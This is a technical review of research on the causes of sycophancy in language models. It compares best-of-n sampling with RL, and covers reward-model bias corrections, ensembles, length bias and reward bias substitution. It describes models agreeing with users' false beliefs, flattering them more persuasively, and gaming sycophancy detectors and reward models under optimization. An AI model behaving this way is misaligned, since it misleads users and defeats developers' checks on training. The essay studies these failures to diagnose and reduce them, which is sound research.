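Best-of-n sampling used answers from the helpful-only Claude 1.3, while RL started from Claude 2's own supervised checkpoint. The direction in which a reward model pushes a policy depends on the answers the policy already writes, and the misconception test gives an idea of how much. Suppose a policy agrees with a misconception half the time, and let W be the chance that an agreeing answer outscores a correcting one. If the policy corrects people in a single curt sentence, W might be near the test's 95%, and best-of-2 sampling would raise agreement from 50% to 73%. If its corrections include explanations, W on the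 hardest claims might be near 45%, and agreement would fall to 48%. Both values of W are probably too high for ordinary sycophantic answers, because the test used the best of 4,096. Still, the same reward model and optimizer can push two policies in opposite directions just because the policies word their corrections differently. If Claude 1.3 corrected users gracefully and the early Claude 2 did not, mimicry could have fallen in one and risen in the other with no fault in RL.

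The two methods also used different prompts. Best-of-n sampling used the reward model to choose among answers to the test prompts themselves. RL optimized answers to a broad mix of training prompts, which may have included few or no questions about misattributed poems. The mimicry curve for RL therefore shows how training on other requests affected answers about poems, and a habit can spread this way even to prompts on which the reward model would score it poorly.

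The optimization pressure in the two experiments also can't be compared directly. Best-of-n sampling stopped at n = 32, a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, and the paper gives neither the KL divergence nor the average score that Claude 2 reached during RL. Mimicry could have started to rise beyond n = 32, as agreement did in the earlier example with charming and clumsy answers.

RL on the older 52-billion-parameter model produced no clear trend in mimicry, so RL does not always increase it. But that run had its own reward model, starting policy and training prompts, so it is unclear which of these made the difference.

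The paper does not report two measurements that would have helped explain the disagreement. The first is best-of-n sampling on the same poems from Claude 2's checkpoint just before RL. If mimicry rose there too, the difference between the two starting policies would explain the disagreement. The second is the reward model's scores for the replies in which the finished Claude 2 accepted a wrong poet, and for corrections written to the same prompts. If the corrections scored higher, the reward model could not have favored mimicry on those prompts, and the training would have added it in some other way.

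Sharma and colleagues did not claim to have separated the reward model's role from the reinforcement learning algorithm's. They wrote that the effects of optimizing against a reward model also depend on details of the optimization approach, and left the interaction between the two for future work. They concluded that human preference judgments probably cause part of the sycophancy. The feedback results and the comparison with the prompted reward model support that conclusion, and neither depends on explaining the mimicry curve.

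### How much of the sycophancy came before RL?

One reading of these experiments is that RL is not the main cause of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy before any RL and almost no change after it, and Claude 2 was sycophantic before its RL stage began. Yao and colleagues cite two other results from 2023 that support this reading. Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's pretrained PaLM models with 62 billion parameters or more, and found that supervised instruction tuning, with no RL, increased it. A writer known as nostalgebraist repeated one of the opinion tests from Perez and colleagues on OpenAI's models. The pretrained models were hardly sycophantic, but some of the later instruction-tuned ones clearly were, including text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RL, and text-davinci-002, which it trained with a supervised method. Earlier models trained with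 the same supervised method were not sycophantic. This suggests that the training examples mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

On this reading, the best-of-n result for Claude 2 is strange, and it weakens the case for blaming the reward model as much as the case for blaming RL. Reward models can still contribute, since optimizing long enough against one that favors sycophancy will produce more of it. On this reading, though, most of the sycophancy people notice in assistants can be explained without such heavy optimization.

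One argument against this reading is that all of the evidence concerns models from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since had stronger reasons to optimize for user approval, including scores on public leaderboards where users vote between answers, and OpenAI blamed the GPT‑4o episode on a reward based partly on users' ratings. A flat curve in a 2022 experiment is poor evidence about that kind of reward.

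A pretrained model also can't be assumed to be free of RL's effects. Since about late 2023, the web text used for pretraining has contained many conversations with ChatGPT and similar assistants. If RLHF made those assistants flatter people, a new model can learn to do the same from the transcripts and show it when prompted to act as a chatbot. It would then be sycophantic before its own RL started, and RL might add nothing because the model would already agree with users about as much as the reward model favors.

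This argument cannot explain the earliest results. Perez and colleagues trained their models before ChatGPT existed, and PaLM also predates it, so the sycophancy in those pretrained models must have come mostly from text that people wrote. The argument is much stronger for recent work that follows open models through each stage of training. Some of the deference that Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models could come from text generated by older chatbots, though the sycophancy in PaLM suggests that human-written text is enough to produce it.

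The line between RL and supervised fine-tuning is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. If developers fine-tune a model on answers that raters scored highly, they are still optimizing for raters' approval, only more gently. The sycophancy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 would then reflect raters' preferences even though the model was trained without RL. That would mean the RL algorithm was not to blame, but the feedback might be.

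Claude 2's training data ended in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when chatbot transcripts were still a small part of the web. The sycophancy it showed at the start of RL therefore probably came from human writing or from the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. The paper does not describe those examples or measure sycophancy before and after that stage, so we can't tell from it how much each source contributed.

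## What happens when only the reward model's bias is corrected?

An experiment that complements an optimizer ablation keeps the training method the same and removes one preference from the reward model. If a policy flatters users more often after optimization against the original reward model, but not after optimization against a version that no longer favors flattery, then the reward model's preference caused the increase.

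This argument depends on how far the correction goes. Suppose the starting policy agrees with false claims 40% of the time, and optimization raises the rate to 60%. If optimizing against the corrected reward model leaves the rate at 40%, the original reward model's preference for agreement explains the whole rise. If the rate reaches 50%, either the correction was incomplete or something else contributed. If it falls to 20%, the correction has overshot, and the scores now favor accurate answers. A large enough penalty on flattery will reduce it wherever it came from, so the fall shows that the optimizer responds to the penalty, but not that the original scores were at fault.

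Researchers have several ways to make the correction:

- They can subtract a penalty from the score whenever a detector finds the unwanted trait.
- They can build the detector from a probe, a small classifier that reads the reward model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an answer.
- They can edit the activations themselves, removing the direction that represents the trait before the model computes a score.
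- If a language model grades answers against written instructions, they can rewrite the rubric.

The request for honesty in the Claude 2 experiments was closest to the last of these, because it changed the reward model's input text but not its weights.

### Penalizing sycophantic feedback

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested a probe under best-of-n sampling. They studied feedback sycophancy, in this case commenting more warmly on a poem when the user likes it. They trained the probe on about 400 labeled examples. Some were opinion questions on which any agreement counted as sycophantic. A probe trained only on those penalized all agreement, even with true statements, so they added questions about movie reviews in which an answer counted as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. The final probe classified 94% of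 held-out examples correctly.

They subtracted the probe's output from the reward, scaled so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original score across comments on the same poem. The language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the reward model UltraRM chose the best. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the gap between comments on liked and disliked poems widened with the original scores but narrowed with the penalty.

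The first result implicates UltraRM, and the second shows that a penalty can reverse the effect. The penalty may have worked partly by making the comments blander. In the training examples about poems, the sycophantic comments were strongly positive or negative and the others were neutral, so the probe could have learned to detect strong opinions. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between control and quality for later work.

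An experiment with a second reward model, Starling-RM, shows why a drop in sycophancy after correcting a reward model doesn't prove that the reward model caused the sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling against the original Starling-RM made the comments less sycophantic, so the reward model hadn't favored sycophancy. Adding the penalty still reduced sycophancy further.

The same appendix compares OpenChat-3.5 with Starling-LM, a version of it trained with RL against Starling-RM. Starling-LM was slightly more sycophantic, so RL and best-of-n sampling moved the same starting policy in opposite directions. This comparison is cleaner than the one for Claude 2, where the starting policies differed. But the increase was small for a test of 100 poems, the RL run used other training prompts, and nobody matched the optimization pressure. The researchers also did not train a policy against the penalized reward,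 so we don't know whether the penalty would have prevented the increase.

### Which biases can a correction remove?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove several biases from five public reward models. For hedging, for example, they gave a reward model pairs of answers that were identical except that one began "I'm not entirely sure", and took the average difference in its activations. They used this average as the direction for hedging, and subtracted the part of each activation that lay along it before the model computed its score.

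The correction worked well for hedging. Before it, a hedge made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. Afterward, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points for each model. The correction also reduced a preference for answers in certain positions in a list, although not in every model.

The results for length were more complicated. On grade-school math problems, an older reward model chose the correct answer over an incorrect one 84% of the time when the correct answer was padded, and 50% of the time when it was concise. Removing the length direction brought both figures to about 46%, no better than guessing, so the model's apparent skill on padded answers had been a preference for length. Several newer models had the opposite bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI chose the correct answer 81% of the time when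 it was concise but only 56% when it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to eliminate the preference for long answers, which overcorrected. Their own correction raised the model's accuracy on padded correct answers from 56% to 76%.

Sycophancy was much harder to remove. The researchers took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement usually reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The table gives three examples. The last column covers questions that the reward model got wrong without the user's help.

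| Reward model and test | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, grade-school math | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

Agreement with users who were wrong fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and test, but agreement with users who were right also fell in 18. The direction separates agreement from disagreement, but a sycophancy correction has to separate agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones. Fein and colleagues trained classifiers to make that distinction from the activations, and most did only a little better than chance.

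Human preference data also mix the two kinds of agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three public datasets for how far they validated the user. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, the more validating answer won more often than it lost, by 14 points when the user's claim was factual and valid and by 23 points when it was an invalid moral claim. Training a reward model on such votes encourages both warranted and unwarranted agreement, so a correction that removes the preference for agreement entirely also removes the warranted part.

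Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction under best-of-64 sampling, using answers from a small Llama model. On 807 math questions, the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same question fell in absolute size from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The researchers compared their method with an earlier one that fits a single length adjustment across all prompts. On a set of open-ended prompts, that adjustment reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.116, compared with about 0.10 before correction. Best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt, so a researcher who relied on the pooled figure would think the length bias was gone, and might blame the optimizer for any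 that remained in the chosen answers.

### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

Shapira and colleagues derive exactly how large a penalty on sycophancy should be when RL works perfectly. On a prompt that contains a false belief, perfect RL multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers that agree with the belief and m₀ is the same average among answers that correct it.

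Now subtract λ from the score of every agreeing answer. Each weight e^(βr) becomes e^(β(r−λ)), which is e^(−βλ) times its old value, so RL now multiplies the odds by e^(−βλ) × m₁/m₀. Agreement stays at its starting rate when this factor equals one. If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, RL would reduce agreement anyway and no penalty is necessary. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)).

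The researchers prove that RL with this penalty gives the policy closest to the uncorrected one, in KL divergence, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so the relative odds of any two agreeing answers don't change, and neither do those of any two correcting answers. The policy therefore keeps what it learned from the reward model about clarity or tone within each group.

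In the earlier example, clumsy agreement scores 0, corrections score 1 and charming agreement scores 2, and the starting policy agrees 40% of the time. The formula gives a λ of practically zero at β = 1.1 or below, 0.33 at β = 2 and 0.54 at β = 3, so the right penalty depends on how strongly the policy is optimized. If a developer set λ at 0.33 and then trained at β = 3, agreement would rise to 55%. That is better than the 77% without a penalty, but the remaining 15-point rise could easily be mistaken for a fault in RL.

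The kind of agreement also changes, even though the total stays at 40%. At β = 2 with the correct penalty, charming agreement grows from 10% of all answers to 38%, while clumsy agreement nearly disappears. The policy misleads users no more often than before, but it does so more persuasively.

Best-of-n sampling responds quite differently because it depends only on how the answers rank. Subtracting 0.33 from both kinds of agreement still leaves charming answers above corrections and clumsy ones below them, so the penalty changes nothing at any n. If the penalty exceeded 1, corrections would outscore all agreeing answers, and best-of-8 sampling would almost never agree. Real scores are more spread out, so the effect would be gradual, but the right penalty for one optimizer can still be much too small or too large for the other.

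Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation in practice, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though the rate could still rise on some prompts. Both versions require a detector for agreement and a way to recognize that the user's belief is false. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training. They describe this part of their work as theoretical and cite Papadatos and Freedman for evidence that subtracting an agreement signal works under best-of-n sampling.

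This penalty would not reduce sycophancy that the starting policy already has, so a model that agrees 92% of the time before RL would still agree 92% of the time afterward. The penalty is still useful as an experimental control. If the detector is accurate and λ offsets the reward model's bias toward agreement, the reward gives agreement no net advantage, so a rise in sycophancy during an actual training run would point to RL as the cause.

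### Rewriting the rubric under RL

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta changed the reward and kept the RL algorithm fixed. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO sampled eight answers and made those that scored above the group's average more likely. A larger language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric.

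The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric that stressed each one. They paired each rubric with one that suppressed the value and rewarded its opposite. The supportiveness rubric rewards answers that validate the user's views, and its counterpart rewards answers that challenge them when warranted. Including a value-neutral baseline rubric, there were 41 training runs of 1,000 steps each, all with the same starting policy, settings and 30,823 prompts. None of the rubrics mentions sycophancy.

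The researchers then gave each trained model about 3,300 test messages and counted inappropriate agreement, where the model validated or failed to challenge a claim it should have pushed back on. The average rate was 39.9% with the rubrics that stressed a value and 36.9% with those that suppressed it, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The neutral rubric gave 37.9%. The gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

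All 20 pairs differed in the same direction, which would be very unlikely by chance. Only the rubric changed within a pair, so the reward caused the difference. But the researchers used a language model to choose, from about 3,600 values, those most likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Some of the resulting rubrics reward sycophancy almost explicitly. The one for social harmony rewards answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The 2.95 points therefore don't show how much sycophancy an ordinary rubric would cause by accident.

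The team repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, and the gaps went both ways. Stressing self-expression, with a rubric that rewards making the user feel understood and validated, increased inappropriate agreement relative to suppressing that value. Stressing realistic expectations, with a rubric that penalizes leaving a user's unrealistic assumptions uncorrected, decreased it. This is also evidence about RL, because if GRPO pushed models toward agreement regardless of the reward, the gaps would not track the content of the rubrics like this.

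Rubrics that rewarded correction and bluntness lowered inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral rubric. Either most of the 37.9% came from the starting policy, or 1,000 steps at a low learning rate were not enough to change it. The growing gap suggests that longer training would have had more effect. The experiment covers only one small model, and the published error bars reflect the choice of test messages but not variation between training runs.

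GRPO may also make partial corrections less effective. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If eight answers were equally good except that some agreed with the user, a one-point bonus for agreement would produce almost the same training signal as a bonus of a tenth of a point. Shrinking a bias therefore helps only when other differences between the answers outweigh the remaining bias.

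### The GPT-4o rollback as an uncontrolled case

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update of April 2025 resembles this experiment in a real product, but it changed several things at once. It added a reward signal from users' ratings, along with changes to memory and data, and sycophancy rose. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account as consistent with the view that preference signals drive sycophancy. Because the rollback reversed all these changes together, it showed only that something in the update was responsible.

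Memory may also have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before each test message to 14 finished models, with no further training. When the profile matched the person the message was written for, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average and by 21 points in GPT‑4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI withdrew. The average rise is more than twice the gap between the rubrics. Because the profiles were synthetic and came directly before the question, the figures don't establish how much memory contributed in ChatGPT. They show that sycophancy can rise substantially with no change in the reward.

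### When the correction causes a new fault

A correction can also change traits it wasn't meant to affect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four random seeds per setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change.

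Without the penalty, RL left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels. A researcher who saw only the penalized runs might blame RL or the reward model for overconfidence that the penalty had caused. One possible reason for this effect is that dropping hedges and explanations is an easy way to shorten an answer.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and prove that the usual checks can't detect it. Developers typically test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the policy will write different ones. The researchers show that a successful correction, one that shifts the problem to another trait and one that makes answers worse can all receive identical scores on the fixed set, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every answer. They examined 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out the two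 bad outcomes. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward, by best-of-n sampling or by training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with accuracy.

Two of these experiments come close to testing a correction under both methods, because the GRPO runs used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues studied. Under best-of-64 sampling, removing the length direction from this model did no visible harm, and the accuracy of the chosen answers on math questions went from 68.3% to 68.5%. Under GRPO, a length penalty on the same model made the policy less accurate on trivia. However, one experiment removed a direction while the other subtracted a fixed amount of reward per token, the second correction was probably much stronger, and the experiments tested accuracy differently. They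 therefore don't show that length corrections are safe under best-of-n sampling and risky under RL. Running the per-token penalty under best-of-n sampling as well would show whether GRPO was responsible for the harm.

### Gaming the detector

A detector can also work well under best-of-n sampling but fail under RL. In best-of-n sampling, the detector is applied only to answers from the starting policy, which are usually the kind its developers tested it on. RL changes the policy, and any style of flattery the detector misses will earn higher scores than the styles it catches. Shapira and colleagues expect this to be the main difficulty with their penalty. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement, so any practical detector will make systematic errors that the optimizer can exploit. Papadatos and Freedman likewise warn that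 probes can be brittle.

In the example with charming and clumsy agreement, suppose a developer sets a heavy penalty of 2 points, but the detector misses one charming answer in ten. The missed answers make up 1% of what the starting policy writes. Under best-of-8 sampling, the correction appears to work very well, because agreement falls from 57% to 8%. But under perfect RL at β = 5, agreement reaches 71%, almost all of it in the style the detector misses.

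Best-of-n sampling would reach the same point at larger n. At n = 128, the chosen answer would agree about 72% of the time, but best-of-8 sampling applies too little pressure to expose the gap in the detector. A developer who validated the penalty at n = 8 and then trained a policy would see sycophancy return only after RL, even though the flaw was in the corrected reward.

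## Do the same reward models cause the same failures under both methods?

In theory, a flaw in the reward can stay hidden under best-of-8 sampling and then ruin an RL run. Testing whether this happens in practice requires running real reward models through both methods. The main experiments date from 2023, used small models and measured general answer quality. Shapira and colleagues returned to the question in 2026, this time looking at sycophancy.

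### Measuring the tilt toward agreement

In Shapira and colleagues' theory, the sign of the reward tilt predicts whether light optimization will raise or lower sycophancy. They measured the tilt with three public reward models: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), a 3-billion-parameter model based on OpenLLaMA, and Beaver-7B. Developers trained all three on human comparisons rather than AI judgments, for use in RLHF.

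The prompts came from the test set for Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy study, and most are factual questions. In some, the user suggests an answer. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges an answer by asking "Are you sure?"

For each prompt, the reward models scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. On the muscle question, an agreeing answer claims that the body converts muscle into fat, and a correcting answer says that it can't. Two different language models were instructed to write these answers, so that the result would not depend on one model's tendencies.

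Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user asked "Are you sure?" and similar for all three reward models, although the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

This share should be treated as approximate for two reasons. First, the models were instructed not to admit in agreeing answers that the user might be wrong, so those answers may score higher because they sound more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may give higher scores to an assertive or encouraging style, and that they did not control for length or sentiment. Second, some of the prompts may not contain a false belief. One sample prompt asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue, and the researchers list 1,817 of the 8,339 prompts as ones in which the user suggests the correct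 answer. If those 1,817 counted toward the 30–40%, part of the measured tilt is not sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt back to the raters. If a reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, its tilt on a prompt has the same sign as the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one. They conjecture, but did not test, that raters' bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are feedback of this kind, since users rate answers to their own questions.

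### The sign test

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-n sampling with the same reward model, drawing answers from a Llama 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As n grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on the positive-tilt prompts and less often on the negative-tilt ones.

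This result was not guaranteed, even though the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The tilt came from answers that other models wrote under instruction, while best-of-n sampling chose among answers that the Llama model wrote on its own. The tilt and best-of-n sampling can also point in opposite directions, as an invented example showed earlier, though in these two groups they mostly did not. Because the result is about group averages, it doesn't show how often the tilt predicts the change on a single prompt.

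For RL, the researchers compared the same Llama model with a version trained with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, which they present as further support for the theory. Their appendix describes a comparison within each group of prompts, but they report only the overall result. The tilt has therefore predicted the direction of change under best-of-n sampling, but has not yet been shown to do so prompt by prompt under RL.

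The overall increase is a little surprising. If 35% of prompts have a positive tilt, weak optimization should reduce sycophancy on the other 65%. If it fell by 10 points on those, it would have to rise by about 19 points on the positive-tilt prompts to keep the average unchanged, and the average went up. This is quite possible if the starting policy already corrected users on most of the negative-tilt prompts, because there would be little agreement left to remove. PPO could also have optimized hard enough to promote a few overrated agreeing answers on prompts where corrections scored higher on average. Or the policy might have learned to agree from other training prompts.

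The PPO run also seems to have used a different reward model. The name of the PPO checkpoint points to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, in which Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama 3 model with PPO against their own reward model, which scores an answer piece by piece. According to Hugging Face's *rlhflow-llama-3-sft-segment Model Card*, that reward model started from the same fine-tuned Llama model and learned from a public collection of human preference data. It is not one of the three whose tilt Shapira and colleagues measured. The comparison therefore changes both the optimizer and the reward model, so a drop in sycophancy under PPO would not have counted against the theory either.

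### Reward models that agree until the answers change

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that differences between reward models can matter a good deal, even when the models learn from the same data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they saw. The researchers then turned each one into a reward model five times, with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for every size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and writing summaries that stay true to the source.

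The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest summarization models predicted which summary people had preferred 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models disagreed much more about which answers were best. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners out of 16 answers more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful answers. One reward model's winner also got clearly lower scores from reward models with a different pretraining run. Models from the same run scored it higher, so they probably shared some of the first model's mistakes.

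The researchers saw the same problem under RL. They trained summarization policies with PPO against a single reward model, sampled new summaries every 2,000 steps, and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed least.

Both methods favor answers that the reward model in use overrates, and another reward model with the same test accuracy may not overrate them. A study of sycophancy therefore has to measure the tilt with the reward model used in training. Shapira and colleagues found similar shares of positive-tilt prompts for their three reward models, but these may not have been the same prompts.

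### Ensembles under best-of-n sampling and PPO

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several into an ensemble should cancel some of them out. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this under both best-of-n sampling and PPO in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their setup followed that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as the gold reward. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons with different seeds. In most experiments they reversed the labels on 25% of the comparisons, to match the approximate rate at which human raters disagree.

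They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty that grows with the disagreement among the five. The second and third are conservative because they give lower scores than the average does to answers that only some of the reward models rate highly.

Under best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 12,500, the two conservative methods showed no overoptimization, but plain averaging overoptimized when the comparisons were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than that of single reward models with noisy comparisons, and up to about 30% higher with clean ones.

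Under PPO, the conservative methods alone reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) stopped it without noticeable loss of quality, and the gold reward stayed stable even when the researchers extended training to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably.

The table gives the chance that an ensemble's answer beats a single reward model's answer on the gold reward, so 50% means no improvement. All the comparisons were noisy.

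| Reward model size and method | Best-of-12,500 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters, average | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million parameters, average minus disagreement penalty | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, average | 72.3% | 56.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, average minus disagreement penalty | 73.8% | 63.1% |

Averaging did almost as well as the disagreement penalty under best-of-n sampling. Under PPO it did worse, and with the smallest reward models it gave no real advantage over a single model. This is probably because an average still rises when one member greatly overrates an answer, and PPO can keep moving toward such answers. Consistent with this, the researchers found that with noisy comparisons, disagreement among the five reward models grew by a factor of about 2.5 when PPO trained against the average, but by only about 20% when it trained against the penalized version.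 A developer who tested plain averaging only with best-of-n sampling would have overestimated how well it works under PPO.

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, however, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and best when their members came from different pretraining runs, but that some failures remained because every member made the same mistake. Summaries tuned for factual accuracy were too short, and those tuned for quality were too long. Assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, all the reward models gave a good score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question.

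Part of the disagreement comes from the different setups. Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model both to supply the comparisons and to judge the results. That model's preferences are correct by definition, so bias in human feedback can't show up as an error. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, from which every member of an ensemble can learn the same bias.

Sycophancy is probably a shared bias of this kind, if raters do prefer agreement, so an ensemble would help less with it than with random errors. How much less depends on whether the reward models favor agreeing with the user on the same prompts. Suppose three reward models each did so on 35% of prompts, independently of one another. At least two of them would favor agreeing on about 28% of prompts, but all three on only 4%, so combining them cautiously could remove much of the problem. If all three favored agreeing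 on the same 35%, combining them would remove almost nothing.

Running five reward models also takes a lot of compute, and later work has tried to reduce it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three scoring outputs and found that this reduced the fall in gold reward under PPO. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that shared most of their weights but had small trained additions resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their final scoring layer.

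### Answer length

Length is a useful second trait because anyone can measure it without a judge. The two methods can push it in opposite directions. Coste and colleagues printed sample answers from their final systems, including some that had optimized against a single reward model. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-12,500 sampling returned one sentence, which named the right airport and then discussed flights from San Francisco. The PPO policy also named the right airport but repeatedly called it a major hub in slightly different words. Asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, the PPO policy repeated itself until its answer broke off mid-sentence, probably because it had reached the 256-token limit.

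The researchers' explanation is that the reward model had learned to favor long answers regardless of content. If so, best-of-n sampling may not have returned long answers because the starting policy, a small model trained on fairly short examples, wrote very few long, repetitive ones even in 12,500 attempts. PPO could lengthen its answers a little at a time. Alternatively, the reward model may not have favored length among ordinary answers, and only began to when PPO had moved the policy far away from them. In both cases the reward model overrated the bad answers, which scored well on it and badly on the gold reward. But these are two sample prompts, and the paper does not give average lengths for the two methods.

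Yin and colleagues report average lengths, but only for PPO. The Llama 3 model that Shapira and colleagues also used wrote an average of 1,221 characters per answer on a standard set of requests before RL and 2,264 afterward. Its win rate against a reference model, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 9.5% to 28.6%, while its length-corrected win rate rose from 16.3% to 25.1%. The gain was about 19 points without the correction and 9 with it, so perhaps half of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. This may be the model that grew more sycophantic in the test by Shapira and colleagues. Some of that change could also come from its longer answers, for example if they leave more room to accept the user's point before correcting it.

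How PPO uses the reward model also matters. In another experiment, with the small model Phi3-mini, Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, trained to score whole answers, with one trained to score segments, which are short stretches of text that hold together in meaning. They used each reward model both to give a single score at the end and to give a score for every segment.

| Training | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
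|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,473 | 14.4% | 18.9% |
| Whole-answer reward model, one score per answer | 2,164 | 29.1% | 27.1% |
| Whole-answer reward model, a score per segment | 691 | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Segment reward model, one score per answer | 2,079 | 28.2% | 27.2% |
| Segment reward model, a score per segment | 2,257 | 34.5% | 31.1% |

With the same RL algorithm, the whole-answer reward model made answers about 50% longer when it scored them once and less than half as long when it scored every segment. PPO adds up the segment scores, so if unfinished pieces of text tend to score below average, extra segments lower the total reward and the policy learns to stop early. Yin and colleagues don't test this explanation, and conclude only that rewarding segments requires a reward model trained to score them.

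It is hard to say whether the reward model or the RL caused the short answers. A choice in how to run the RL led the reward model to score a kind of text it had never been trained to score. Best-of-n sampling with one score per answer would not have revealed this problem, because it does not arise there.

### Forecasting an RL run

Best-of-n sampling takes little compute compared with training a policy, at least for small n, so developers would like to use it to predict what a reward model will do under RL. These experiments suggest that it can give an early warning of problems, but that finding none is weak evidence that RL will avoid them. Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to see with best-of-n sampling when the comparisons were clean, so they used noisy comparisons in some of their charts. Their largest test sampled 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and took about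 700 GPU-hours, but reached a KL divergence of only 8.4 nats from the starting policy.

An early warning would still be valuable, because accuracy on held-out comparisons, the usual check on a reward model, seems to be a poor guide. In one set of five reward models, the one with the worst result on held-out data did not overoptimize under best-of-n sampling, while others with better results did. The next step would be to check whether the reward models that fail under best-of-n sampling also fail under PPO. Coste and colleagues chart all five separately for each method, but five models are too few for a reliable answer.

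The work from 2026 has not settled this. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Shapira and colleagues' experiment could test it for sycophancy with one change. The segment reward model that apparently drove their PPO run is public, so someone could score the 128 answers to each prompt with it, sort the prompts by its tilt toward agreement, and compare the policy before and after PPO in each group. If agreement rose only where the tilt was positive, the tilt would have predicted the effect of PPO. If agreement also rose where the tilt was negative, the next step would be to check whether best-of-n sampling with the same reward model raised it there too.

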